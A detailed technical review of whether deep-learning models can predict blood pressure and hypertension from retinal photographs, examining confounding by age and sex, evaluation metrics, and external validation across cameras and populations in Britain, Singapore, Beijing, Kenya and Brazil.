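The women's result shows that a network can predict systolic pressure without using sex, but the network may still have used age. In *Environmental and Genetic Contribution to Hypertension Prevalence*, a survey in Sardinia, age and other personal characteristics explained more of the variation in systolic pressure in women than in men. If the same is true in Qatar, estimating age could help a network trained on women more than one trained on men. The gap between 0.44 and 0.19 therefore does not show that women's retinas contain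 more information about pressure.

The network predicted testosterone only by recognising sex. When trained on everyone, it had an R² of 0.54, higher than for blood pressure. When trained and tested on women alone, it had an R² of 0.03, and on men alone 0.04. Men have far more testosterone than women, so a network that outputs one value for men and another for women does well in a mixed group but can't predict differences within either sex.

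Dividing the testosterone results by age would not have exposed this. R² stayed between 0.45 and 0.61 within the four age bands because each band included both sexes. Grouping by one characteristic controls only for that characteristic. For blood pressure, Gerrits and colleagues held age nearly fixed in one experiment and sex fixed in another, but never both at once, so the regression is their only comparison that accounts for both.

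### A limit on what age can explain

A short calculation gives a further test without new data. If a photograph contains information about blood pressure only because it contains information about age, it would be useless for predicting pressure among people of the same age. The best a network could do is estimate a person's age from the photograph and output the average pressure for that age.

If pressure rises steadily with age, the correlation between the network's output and the measured pressure is the product of two others: the correlation between estimated and true age, and the correlation between true age and pressure. Squaring both sides gives:

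highest R² for pressure = R² for age from the photograph × R² for pressure from age

Google's network predicted age with an R² of 0.74 and systolic pressure with an R² of 0.36 in UK Biobank. If it predicted systolic pressure only by estimating age, age would have to explain about 49% (0.36 ÷ 0.74) of the variance in systolic pressure.

Age explains far less than 49% of the variance in systolic pressure. *Educational attainment as a modifier for the effect of polygenic scores* gives standard deviations for UK Biobank of 8.1 years for age and 18.6 mmHg for systolic pressure. For age to explain 49% of the variance, average pressure would have to rise by 1.6 mmHg per year of age, so 65-year-olds would average 32 mmHg more than 45-year-olds. A more typical rise of 0.8 mmHg a year would explain only about 12% and would limit the network's R² to 0.09.

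In the Sardinian survey, age, sex, body mass index, alcohol, education, smoking and exercise together explained 30.8% of the variance in systolic pressure. If the figure were the same in UK Biobank, a network that predicted all seven perfectly from the photograph would reach an R² of only 0.31 from those factors alone.

The network may contain a better estimate of age than the one it outputs. Even if that estimate were perfect, age would have to explain 36% of the variance in blood pressure for age alone to account for the result. This weaker limit holds whether or not pressure rises steadily with age, because a prediction based only on age can't explain more of the variance than age itself does.

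The calculation is less decisive in Qatar, where ages varied more (a standard deviation of 13.0 years). The network there had an R² of 0.89 for age, so age would have to explain 45% of the variance in systolic pressure. That requires a rise of only 0.8 mmHg per year of age, which is steep for so young a group but possible. A network can get a good R² from age alone only if it is tested on people of widely differing ages.

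The limit rules out age as the whole explanation in UK Biobank, but it does not show that the rest of the signal comes from the effect of pressure on the vessels. Body weight, ethnicity, diabetes and medication are all related to blood pressure and may also leave traces in a photograph.

### Adding a photograph to age and sex

The most practical comparison is between a model given age and sex and one given age, sex and the photograph. Baharoon and colleagues made this comparison in their Saudi study. They trained one model on photographs, a second on age and sex, and a third, HyMNet, on all three.

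Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive results that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model based on age and sex had a precision of 0.662 and a recall of 0.871, which gives an F1 score of 0.752.

| Model | F1 (95% confidence interval) | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
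| Photograph only | 0.745 (0.719 to 0.772) | 0.690 (0.657 to 0.724) |
| Age and sex only | 0.752 (0.727 to 0.778) | 0.694 (0.661 to 0.727) |
| HyMNet: photograph, age and sex | 0.771 (0.747 to 0.796) | 0.705 (0.672 to 0.738) |

Age and sex alone predicted hypertension as well as RETFound did from a photograph. HyMNet, which combines the photograph with age and sex, did significantly better than the photograph alone. But its F1 was 0.013 higher than that of age and sex alone, with a confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.032, so the study did not establish that adding the photograph improved on age and sex.

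The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their width is about right for a test set of 1,000 independent photographs, but the photographs came from only 249 people, some of whom had dozens. The age data also look faulty. The standard deviation of age among people without hypertension is 31.8 years in the published paper but about 15 in an earlier version. If some recorded ages are wrong, they would have made the model based on age and sex less accurate, and the true gain from adding the photograph could be even smaller.

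F1 also depends heavily on how common the condition is. In this dataset, 59% of the photographs came from people with hypertension. Labeling everyone hypertensive would give a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.74, almost equal to the photograph model's.

The same effect distorts the comparison between people with and without diabetes. HyMNet had an F1 score of 0.796 for people with diabetes and 0.466 for the others, and Baharoon and colleagues concluded that the model relies strongly on diabetes. The table compares these scores with those from calling everyone hypertensive, calculated from each group's hypertension rate in the whole dataset.

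| Group | Photographs from people with hypertension | F1 of calling everyone hypertensive | F1 of HyMNet | AUC of HyMNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 68% | 0.81 | 0.796 | 0.680 |
| Without diabetes | 14% | 0.24 | 0.466 | 0.704 |

In people with diabetes, HyMNet did no better on F1 than the trivial rule. The AUC, which does not depend on how common hypertension is, was about the same in people with and without diabetes. The gap in F1 therefore comes mostly from the difference in how common hypertension is, and does not show that the model works better in people with diabetes.

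Diabetes could still be a proxy for hypertension in this dataset. Knowing only whether a person had diabetes would give an AUC of about 0.66, close to the photograph model's 0.690. Testing the model in people without diabetes would settle the matter, but too few of them had hypertension. According to the earlier version of the paper by Baharoon and colleagues, 668 of the 703 people with hypertension had diabetes, which leaves 35 without it and only about seven of those in the test set.

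### Matching people and erasing age

In a stricter design, researchers match each person who has a condition with someone of the same sex and nearly the same age who does not, then test whether the model can still tell the two groups apart. Age and sex don't help the model within these pairs, so any AUC above 0.5 comes from something else.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) combined matching with a technique called erasure. A foundation model turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. Sharma found the combinations of numbers that best indicated age and sex, removed them, and retrained a simple classifier on what was left. If the classifier gets worse, it may have been using age as a shortcut, or the disease may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes real signs of disease. This overlap is a serious possibility in hypertension, since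 age and high blood pressure both affect the walls of the arterioles. Matching distinguishes the two explanations because real signs of disease still help the classifier when it compares people of the same age, while an age shortcut does not.

Sharma applied the full test to photographs of eyes with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. In one small dataset where the healthy people were younger than the patients, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC by up to 0.09. The loss disappeared when the two groups were matched on age, so the classifiers had been using age as a shortcut.

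For hypertension, Sharma ran only the erasure step, on 6,713 photographs from a public Chinese dataset.

| Input to the classifier | AUC for hypertension | Change after erasing age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | 0.525 | – |
| RETFound | 0.757 | −0.005 |
| DINOv2 | 0.826 | −0.003 |
| Dual-IFM, another retinal model | 0.782 | +0.005 |

Age and sex barely predicted hypertension here, while the photographs did predict it, and erasing age and sex hurt prediction no more than erasing randomly chosen directions. This looks like the clearest separation of hypertension from age in any of these studies. But the labels come from diagnostic keywords that describe each eye, so "hypertension" probably means retinopathy that a doctor had seen in the photograph, which is a different and easier target. The erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still estimate from RETFound's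 numbers whether a person was over 60 about as well as before.

Sharma also found that a model can come to depend more on age without any change in its AUC. After fine-tuning on the small glaucoma dataset, RETFound's AUC stayed at about 0.83, while the correlation between its glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Any team with a hypertension model could check this correlation using only the scores and ages of people without hypertension.

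### Whether high blood pressure looks like ageing

If hypertension made a retina look older, a network trained to estimate age should overestimate the ages of people with hypertension. In *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020) trained such a network on 216,866 photographs from a Korean hospital's health checks, all of people with no hypertension, diabetes or history of smoking.

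The R² for age was 0.92 in healthy people and 0.75 in people with hypertension. Most of this drop comes from the narrower spread of ages in the hypertension group, although Kim and colleagues took it as a sign that hypertension changes the retina differently from ageing. The standard deviation of age was 15.8 years in the healthy group and 9.7 in the hypertension group. With errors of the same size, that difference alone would lower R² from 0.92 to about 0.79. The MAE, which does not depend on the spread of ages in this way, rose only from 3.06 to 3.46 years.

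The average estimates at each age are more informative. The table gives the estimated age minus the true age, in years, calculated from the group averages.

| True age | Healthy people | People with hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 50 to 59 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 60 to 69 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 70 to 79 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The network estimated that people with hypertension in their forties and fifties were less than half a year older than healthy people of the same age. After 60, it estimated that they were younger than healthy people. It underestimated the ages of older people in both groups, as networks tend to when their predictions are uncertain, but more so for those with hypertension. Its accuracy on the healthy group may be inflated, because Kim and colleagues divided that group's photographs at random and treated a person's photographs from different years as separate,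 so some people were probably in both the training and the test data.

Hypertension therefore hardly affects what this network used to estimate age. This suggests that the retinal signs of age and of high blood pressure are at least partly distinct, which is mildly encouraging for predicting hypertension. But networks trained to predict blood pressure may not use the signs that are distinct from those of age.

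### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many teams use heat maps to try to determine what a network relies on. Baharoon and colleagues' map for their photograph model highlighted the blood vessels and the edge of the optic disc. Google's maps highlighted the vessels for predictions of blood pressure, but also for predictions of age and smoking.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the network needed the parts of the retina that its heat maps highlighted, which for age were mainly the vessels. They used software to paint over the vessels with the surrounding background, then trained and tested the network again on the altered photographs. The network estimated age almost as well from the rest of the retina, as the MAE in healthy people rose only from 3.06 to 3.19 years. The new heat maps still highlighted the areas where the vessels had been. For sex, however, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.68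 without the vessels, and to 0.88 when the team instead painted over the fovea, the centre of the macula.

Removing a structure from the images and retraining is a better test than a heat map of whether a network needs that structure. A heat map shows only location. If it highlights an arteriole, the network may be responding to the vessel's width, colour, branching or age-related stiffness.

### Generated images

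*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a paper on retinal imaging, describes counterfactual images, which are artificial versions of a picture with small, realistic changes that alter a classifier's decision. These images can show what kind of change a network responds to.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method on UK Biobank photographs in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They first trained a classifier that detected systolic pressure above 140 mmHg with an AUC of 0.778. They then trained an image generator to redraw photographs so that the classifier scored the new version nearly the same as the original. The generator has many internal settings that each change some aspect of the picture. A program varied them one at a time and picked those that changed the classifier's score most. Finally, a panel that included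 an ophthalmologist, engineers and social scientists looked at pairs of images and described the difference.

Narrower arterioles raised the classifier's score for high systolic pressure, and wider veins raised its score for smoking. Cohort studies that measured vessels had found the same associations, and the classifier had not been instructed to look for them. These results are better evidence than a heat map would be that a network responds to an effect of pressure on the eye.

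The method does not show how much of the AUC of 0.778 comes from narrowing and how much from age or other features. Lang and colleagues also say that they did not design it to establish causes. For example, adding thicker eyeliner to photographs of the outside of the eye raised the score of their classifier for low haemoglobin, and the same change raised a classifier's score for female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Anyone who saw only the haemoglobin result might have looked for a biological explanation. Checking whether a change also affects the scores for age and sex is an easy safeguard, and it applies equally to narrow arterioles.

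Another weakness is that one network may detect a characteristic in a generated image when another does not. Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież (2026), in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*, generated retinal photographs with specified age, sex, body mass index and hypertension status. When they evaluated the images with the foundation model that had helped to generate them, these characteristics were easy to detect, often easier than in real photographs. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used separate classifiers trained only on real photographs.

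Just compressing and rebuilding a real photograph lowered the R² for age from 0.62 to 0.40, while accuracy for hypertension fell only from 71.7% to 69.8%. If the 3,942 photographs from people with hypertension came from the full test set of 11,780, that small drop is weak evidence that the hypertension classifier does not depend on age. Calling nobody hypertensive would then be right 67% of the time, so accuracy would have had little room to fall. A more demanding test of the narrowing that Lang and colleagues found would be to show their altered images to a second network, trained separately on real photographs, and record its estimates of both blood pressure and age.

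## Tests on other populations and other cameras

Most of the scores so far come from test groups in the same study as the training group. Both groups joined in the same way, were photographed with the same camera and had their blood pressure measured by the same routine. A clinic that adopts a model will have different patients and often a different camera. External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different source to see how much of its accuracy remains.

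Few teams have tested their models on other populations or other cameras. Li, Isaksen and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Markers and Diseases Using Retinal Fundus Images*, searched two medical databases in November 2023 for studies that used deep learning on fundus photographs to predict cardiovascular disease or its markers, including blood pressure. Only five of the 24 studies had an external test. Eight used UK Biobank. More than half had first authors working in South Korea, China or Singapore, and none had first authors working in Africa, South America or Australia. Only four teams had published their code, so outsiders could not easily run the missing tests.

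### Why accuracy changes with the people and the camera

The mix of people tested affects a network's score even when the network works as before. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of 35-year-olds and 70% of 70-year-olds have hypertension. Ranking people by age alone then gives an AUC of 0.78 in a group with equal numbers of each age, but 0.5 in a group of only 70-year-olds. Severity also matters, because someone at 180 mmHg is easier to tell from someone at 115 than a person at 142 is from a person at 138.

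Labels also differ between places. Baharoon and colleagues took theirs from doctors' notes in Saudi Arabia, whereas Bressler and colleagues used cuff readings and excluded everyone on blood pressure tablets. A network trained only on untreated people has had no examples of narrowed arterioles in a patient whose cuff reading is 125/75, so it is likely to overestimate the current pressure of treated patients. It also matters which reading is recorded, because in UK Biobank the second reading of a visit was typically 5.6 mmHg lower than the first. Predictions from a model trained on first readings would therefore seem 5 or 6 mmHg too high in a clinic that records the second.

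Cameras differ in colour balance, sharpness, exposure and file compression. A 45-degree photograph spans about 13 mm of retina, so shrinking it to 512 pixels across makes each pixel cover about 25 μm. In the pooled surveys, arterioles were about 2 μm narrower for every extra 10 mmHg of blood pressure, which is less than a tenth of a pixel. A network can use a difference that small only by combining evidence from many stretches of vessel. A lens that slightly blurs the edge of every vessel could shift the network's estimate more than blood pressure does.

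### Ranking and calibration in a new group

A model can perform worse in a new setting in two ways. If the photographs carry a weaker signal of hypertension, the model ranks people wrongly more often and the AUC falls. The model can also rank people just as well but give estimates that are all too high or too spread out, which worsens its calibration without changing the AUC. The AUC was the most common measure in the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, and they note that researchers often overlooked calibration.

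Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. Researchers collect photographs and cuff readings from a few hundred local people and fit a straight line:

corrected pressure = a + b × estimated pressure

The number a moves every estimate up or down by the same amount, and b widens or narrows the differences between them. If a model's estimates average 140 mmHg in a town where cuff readings average 130, and the differences between people are about right, then a is −10 and b is 1. The ranking of people stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the MAE falls. The network needs no further training.

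Probabilities need a similar correction when hypertension is more or less common than it was in the training data. Bayes' rule gives it in terms of odds, the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of hypertension in the new group ÷ odds in the training group)

By the definition that Pushpanathan and colleagues used, 56% of UK Biobank participants have hypertension, compared with 41% in one of the Singapore cohorts. Suppose a model trained in UK Biobank gives a person in that Singapore cohort a probability of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. To correct for the difference in prevalence, we multiply these odds by 0.69, the odds of hypertension in the Singapore cohort, and divide by 1.27, the odds in UK Biobank. The result is about 0.82, or a probability of 0.45. A clinic that refers everyone above 0.5 would refer this person before the correction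 but not after it. The correction assumes that hypertension looks the same in photographs from both places, which fails if the new group has milder cases or was photographed with a different camera.

### From Britain and Singapore to Beijing

Pushpanathan and colleagues trained their model on 113,713 photographs from UK Biobank and 17,783 from a study in Singapore, then tested it on two outside cohorts. The Singapore Prospective Study Programme covered the same city as the Singapore training group and used the same model of camera. The Beijing Eye Study used an older Canon camera, and none of the training photographs were taken with it. In the table, the ages and pressures for the internal test are averages over the two training cohorts, weighted by cohort size.

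| | Internal test, mostly UK Biobank | Second Singapore cohort | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mostly Topcon 3D OCT-1000 | Canon CR-DGi | Canon CR6-45NM |
| Age: average (SD) | 56.7 (8.5) years | 49.8 (11.5) years | 64.2 (9.6) years |
| Systolic pressure: average (SD) | 139.6 (19.9) mmHg | 132.2 (20.7) mmHg | 130.7 (20.7) mmHg |
| AUC for hypertension | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Systolic R², as published | 0.191 | 0.294 | 0.071 |
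| Systolic MAE | 14.1 mmHg | 16.1 mmHg | 18.5 mmHg |

In the second Singapore cohort, the model distinguished people with hypertension from those without it better than in the internal test, but estimated blood pressure less accurately. Its AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.832, the highest in any group, while its MAE rose from 14.1 to 16.1 mmHg. Predicting the cohort's average blood pressure for everyone would have given an MAE of about 16.5 mmHg, only slightly worse than the model's.

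The published R² of 0.294 looks too high for errors of this size. The root mean squared error was 19.6 mmHg and the pressures had a standard deviation of 20.7, so R² as defined earlier is about 0.10. The published figure is probably the squared correlation between estimates and readings, a common alternative that is unaffected by a constant offset or wrong scale. In the internal test, both versions are about 0.19. The gap between 0.29 and 0.10 in Singapore therefore reflects poor calibration, and fitting a line to local readings would reduce the root mean squared error to about 17.4 mmHg (20.7 × √(1 − 0.294)).

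The likely reason is that the model was trained on people whose systolic pressure averaged about 140 mmHg. When a model is uncertain, its estimates stay close to the training average, so they would tend to be too high in a cohort that averages 132. Pushpanathan and colleagues did find systematic error in the systolic estimates for every dataset, including the internal one.

The better ranking in Singapore probably comes from the people in the cohort. Their ages varied more, which helps any model that partly relies on age. Among the photographs of people without hypertension, 49% were of people below 120/80 mmHg, compared with 30% in the internal test, so fewer were of people just under the threshold. Zou and colleagues trained their models in Singapore, and their scores for hypertension were lower in UK Biobank. Both findings fit the idea that hypertension is easier to detect in the Singapore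 cohorts than in UK Biobank, wherever the training photographs come from.

The model performed worse in Beijing on every measure. Predicting the Beijing average for everyone would have given an MAE of about 16.5 mmHg, 2 mmHg less than the model's. The Beijing participants were the oldest of the three groups but had the lowest average systolic pressure, partly because 43% of those with hypertension took medication and had normal readings, compared with 11% in UK Biobank.

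The model has the most trouble separating these well-treated people from people without hypertension. The table compares each type of hypertension with no hypertension. Pushpanathan and colleagues report the AUCs for treated people. The AUC for untreated people can be calculated from their numbers, because the AUC for all hypertension is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of photographs in each group.

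| Type of hypertension | Internal test | Second Singapore cohort | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, readings still high | 0.853 | 0.915 | 0.792 |
| Treated, readings normal | 0.740 | 0.807 | 0.675 |
| Untreated (calculated) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Treated with normal readings, as a share of all hypertension photographs | 13% | 11% | 43% |

If the Beijing test had included the same mix of treated and untreated people as the internal test, its AUC would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.727. The difference in mix therefore accounts for roughly a third of the fall from the internal test's 0.781. For untreated people, the model did almost as well in Beijing as in the internal test.

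The cause of the rest of the fall is unclear because the camera and the population changed together. Pushpanathan and colleagues suggest the different camera and the lack of ethnic diversity in Beijing as possible causes. The lack of diversity is a less convincing explanation, since a third of the Singapore training group was Chinese. Differences in cuffs or in the routine for taking readings could also contribute. Performance can also differ without a change of camera, as it does between UK Biobank centres that all used the same type. To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to photograph the same people with both cameras.

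The model's worse performance in Beijing would matter in a clinic. With the threshold set so that 80% of people without hypertension get a negative result, the model detected 59% of hypertension cases in the internal test, 70% in the second Singapore cohort and 49% in Beijing. To set the threshold this way, a clinic would need to know which value gives 80% for its own patients. If it copied the threshold from the training data, it could get a quite different balance of missed cases and false alarms.

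Eye screening programmes already photograph people with diabetes. For them, the AUC for hypertension was 0.777 in the internal test, 0.793 in the second Singapore cohort and 0.678 in Beijing, each lower than in the whole group. In the internal test, prehypertension (a pressure from 120/80 up to the threshold for hypertension) was barely detectable in people with diabetes, with an AUC of 0.522.

Pushpanathan and colleagues also compare their pressure estimates with those of Rim and colleagues, whose 2020 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* used seven cohorts from South Korea, China, Singapore and the UK. Agrawal and colleagues credit that study with extending the approach from blood pressure to many other measurements of the body. Pushpanathan and colleagues give its systolic MAE as 9.29 mmHg and its R² as 0.31. Google's model had a larger MAE of 11.35 mmHg but a higher R² of 0.36.

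The smaller MAE probably reflects a narrower spread of blood pressures. If errors follow a bell curve, the figures for Rim and colleagues imply that pressures had a standard deviation of about 14 mmHg, compared with 18 mmHg in Google's test group. Pushpanathan and colleagues do not say which of the seven cohorts the quoted figures describe, so the comparison does not show how well Rim and colleagues' model transfers.

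### Three hundred people in Kenya

In 2024 a research team published a test of UK Biobank models on 301 people at two sites in Kenya. None of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed covered Africa. The team collected fundus photographs, blood pressure readings, laboratory results and medical histories. The Kenyan participants were younger than those in UK Biobank and more likely to be Black. Hypertension and diabetes were more common among them, and their average body mass index was higher.

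The AUC for hypertension was 0.765 among the 301 people in Kenya, compared with 0.738 in UK Biobank. That is too few people to detect a small difference reliably. If half the people tested had hypertension, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.82, so the true AUC in Kenya could be a little lower than in Britain or a good deal higher. The result still makes a large drop in AUC unlikely, which is valuable evidence because the populations differed so much.

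The mean absolute errors for systolic and diastolic pressure were similar to those in UK Biobank or slightly larger, and the team concluded that the models may need recalibration. A few hundred people are enough for a simple correction. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the average offset among 301 people has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 mmHg (1.96 × 15 ÷ √301). But the correction depends on good local cuff readings, so a health service would still need cuffs, at least at first.

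Performance seems to drop less for hypertension than for diabetes when models are tested on new populations. In Kenya the AUC for diabetes was 0.762, down from 0.818. In the study by Pushpanathan and colleagues, the AUC for diabetes fell from 0.820 to 0.755 in Singapore and 0.635 in Beijing. They suggest that the retinal signs of hypertension may be more stable across populations. Another possibility is that the hypertension models rely more on age, and age differences show in every population.

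### Tabletop and handheld cameras

Most photographs in these studies come from tabletop cameras with a chin rest. Handheld cameras are cheaper and easier to carry, which matters most in places with few clinicians, where the case for using photographs is strongest. Two public datasets from Brazil include photographs from both kinds of camera and record whether people have hypertension.

The larger one, BRSET, contains 16,266 photographs of 8,524 patients, taken at eye clinics in São Paulo with two tabletop cameras, a Canon and a Nikon (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024). An eye specialist labelled every photograph for disease and quality. The field of view was inadequate in 8.6% of photographs and the focus in 3.3%.

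Aghabeigi Alooghareh, Sheikhey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Comprehensive Analysis of Retinal Fundus Images*, trained six networks on BRSET and reached an AUC of 0.85 for hypertension. They call their study the first to identify hypertension from retinal images with deep networks, but the two Chinese teams had done so in 2020. This AUC is higher than those from Beijing, Britain or Singapore, but several features of the data make it hard to compare with them.

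The ages of BRSET's patients had a standard deviation of 18 years, more than twice that in UK Biobank, so age alone could separate many of the patients with hypertension from those without it. Ages are missing for a third of the data, which makes a proper demographic baseline difficult. The same network had an AUC of only 0.81 for hypertensive retinopathy, whose damage is visible in the photograph. If the network had detected hypertension mainly through damage to the vessels, its AUC should have been higher for retinopathy than for hypertension, but the retinopathy figure is uncertain because only 284 photographs showed the condition.

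The hypertension labels are also weak. Aghabeigi Alooghareh and colleagues inferred them from lists of patients' other illnesses, and only 20% of the photographs are labeled hypertensive. WHO estimates that a third of adults aged 30 to 79 worldwide have hypertension, and these patients were 58 on average. Many patients with hypertension were probably labeled as not having it because nobody at the eye clinic wrote it down. Doctors may also ask about blood pressure more often when a patient has diabetes, in which case a network could score well by detecting diabetes. The team had no second dataset to check any of this.

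The handheld photographs come from *mBRSET*, a dataset by Wu, Restrepo and colleagues. Trained staff took 5,164 pictures of 1,291 people with diabetes at a public health campaign in Itabuna, north-eastern Brazil, in November 2022. They used a Phelcom Eyer, a camera that attaches to a smartphone. One of the researchers works for the camera's manufacturer. More than nine in ten participants had no health insurance, so they resemble the people whom screening most often misses.

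In this dataset, 71% of participants reported having hypertension. Calling everyone hypertensive would give 71% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.83, a high baseline for any model evaluated on those measures. People who don't know they have hypertension count as healthy, as in any survey that relies on self-report. Wu and colleagues tested networks on other tasks, mainly diabetic eye disease.

Training a hypertension model on BRSET and testing it on mBRSET would show whether a Brazilian model works on handheld photographs from another region. But a poor result would be as hard to explain as the one in Beijing, because the two datasets differ in camera, region, share of people with diabetes and source of the labels.

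Paired photographs avoid this problem because they show the same eye. Zhang, Shi and He, in *Improving Consistency in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment*, collected 1,292 pairs, each with one picture from a tabletop Topcon camera and one from a portable Optain camera. They had already trained a network on photographs from British and Chinese cohorts to predict a person's risk of cardiovascular disease on a ten-step scale. On 65 test pairs, the network's predictions for the two pictures had a correlation of only 0.38 and differed by nearly two steps on average. Nothing about the person had changed, so the difference must come from the cameras and how the operators used them.

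The team then trained a second network to redraw each portable photograph as if the tabletop camera had taken it. They trained it to match both the real tabletop photograph and the risk prediction made from that photograph. The correlation rose to 0.83 and the average difference fell to 0.9 steps. Most of the gain came from the redrawing, which raised the correlation to 0.79 even when the training did not compare risk predictions. A method that does not rely on matched pairs reached a correlation of only 0.68, so the paired photographs were probably important.

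The experiment measures how consistent the predictions are between cameras, but not how accurate they are, because the researchers didn't know the actual cardiovascular risk of the people in the pairs. A redrawing network could in principle add details that are typical of tabletop photographs but absent from the person's eye. The predicted risk is also broader than hypertension, since it combines blood pressure with age, smoking and other factors. The team also checked three portable cameras, but with only 11 people. A test for hypertension would need both photographs and several cuff readings from each person.

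### Wider images and maps of capillaries

Some retinal images differ too much from standard photographs for a model to work on both without adaptation. Ultra-widefield cameras capture up to about 200 degrees of the retina in one picture, usually by scanning it with lasers, so the colours are artificial and the edges are stretched. The ultra-widefield study of people in their fifties used vessel widths from the outer retina, which a standard 45-degree photograph does not include. A clinic with ordinary cameras could not use this measure, even if it held up in other groups.

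Optical coherence tomography (OCT) angiography scans the same spot repeatedly with light and maps moving blood from changes in the signal. The resulting grey image shows the capillaries, most of which are too fine to appear in a fundus photograph. High blood pressure affects these vessels too, so the maps might contain information that photographs lack. But the machines cost more than fundus cameras, and fewer clinics have them. Li and colleagues did not include this work in their count of external tests because they excluded studies that used only OCT or other types of eye image.

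### Photographs that never reach the test

Researchers nearly always remove poor photographs before they train or test a model. Zhao and colleagues lost about one person in seven from their UK Biobank data this way. Zhang and colleagues, who studied villagers in central China, used only high-quality images. Pushpanathan and colleagues used software to remove poor photographs from all four of their cohorts, and where an eye had several pictures they kept the best one. They advise care with image quality in clinics, where poorer images are more likely.

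Removing unusable photographs from a test makes a model look better than it would be in use. In the internal test of Pushpanathan and colleagues, the model detected 59% of people with hypertension at a threshold that correctly classified 80% of people without it. Suppose a clinic invites 1,000 people, of whom 560 have hypertension and 143 have no usable photograph. If hypertension is equally common among people with and without usable photographs, the model can detect only 285 of the 560, or 51%. If 70% of those without usable photographs had hypertension, the share detected would fall to 49%.

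Hypertension is probably more common among people missing from the published results because their photographs were unusable. Pupils get smaller and lenses get cloudier with age, so less light reaches the retina and returns to the camera. Diabetes also tends to make pupils smaller and bring cataracts earlier. People who cannot sit still or keep their eyes open, perhaps because of a tremor or a disability, are also harder to photograph. The missing people are therefore likely to be older and sicker than those who remain.

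The proportion of usable photographs also depends on how the operator takes them. In mBRSET, 94% of the handheld camera's photographs were of good quality, a higher share than in UK Biobank. The Brazilian staff first widened the pupils with drops, which UK Biobank did not use. The studies also judged quality differently, one using eye specialists and the other software. Drops blur a person's vision for hours and lengthen the visit, so a quick check in a pharmacy or workplace would probably skip them and get worse pictures.

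A screening service could send everyone without a usable photograph for a cuff measurement. In the example with the higher rate of hypertension, this would find 385 of the 580 people affected (66%) after 143 extra measurements, with all of the improvement coming from the cuff. In a fair external test, researchers would count everyone they invited and report what happens to those without a result, instead of scoring only the usable photographs.

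### When the age signal does not transfer

Age is the characteristic that networks predict best from the retina, but even age predictions can become less accurate in another country. This happened with a model that Ninomiya and colleagues built in Japan to estimate "retinal age" from a fundus photograph. HealthDay's *AI Model of Retinal Age Can Predict Clinical Aging* (2026) reports that they trained the model on 50,595 photographs of 27,214 adults without disease. It averages the outputs of five networks, each of which also learned to predict HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

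Tohoku University's *1枚の眼底写真から体の年齢を示す「網膜年齢」を推定する AIを開発* (2026), the Japanese press release, gives the results for each test group.

| Test group | Eyes or photographs | MAE for age |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, Japanese health checks | 7,288 photographs | 2.78 years |
| Hospital cohort | 135 eyes | 3.39 years |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital, London | 4,992 eyes | 8.63 years |

The error in London was three times that in the internal test. An existing method did slightly worse on the same photographs, with an error of 9.02 years, so the problem is not limited to this model. Tohoku University's English announcement, *AI Can Use a Photo of the Eye to Estimate Retinal Age*, gives an average error of around three years and omits the London figure. The Ophthalmologist's *Retinal Age as Disease Biomarker* (2026) does mention the drop in accuracy, and lists a mostly Asian study population and variable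 image quality among the limitations.

Part of the error may come from the London photographs. They show patients of an eye hospital, many of whom have eye diseases, whereas the training photographs show healthy people at routine checks. Another team trained and tested a retinal-age model on photographs from the same London database, and its average error was still 5.31 years. If the two test groups are comparable, hospital photographs are difficult even for a model trained on them, and moving from Japan to London added perhaps another three years of error.

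Age estimates transfer well in some cases. *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis* describes a retinal ageing clock trained on American photographs from EyePACS, with an error of 2.86 years in EyePACS and 3.30 years in UK Biobank. Google's age estimates also remained accurate across these two sources. The ageing clock's errors, however, were measured only on photographs that had passed a quality filter. Siegfried Wagner of Moorfields, who also worked on the Japanese study, presented research on retinal age at a European congress in 2026. *Studies show strength, limitations of retinal age as biomarker of systemic diseases* (Cimberle and Wagner, 2026) reports that current models have limited reliability and that further studies are needed.

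An age error of this size could distort a blood pressure estimate. If average systolic pressure rises by 0.8 mmHg per year of age, a network that in effect overestimates someone's age by 8.6 years will add about 7 mmHg to their estimated pressure. Local recalibration can remove the error in London if it is mostly in one direction, but not if it varies from person to person, which would also make the network rank people less accurately. The MAE alone does not show which is the case.

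Disagreement among the Japanese model's five networks could help clinics recognise bad estimates. In the hospital cohort, the error in estimated age was 2.87 years when the networks agreed closely and 3.91 years when they disagreed. A hypertension model built from several networks could also report such disagreement, although the networks might all agree on a wrong estimate when the camera is unfamiliar.

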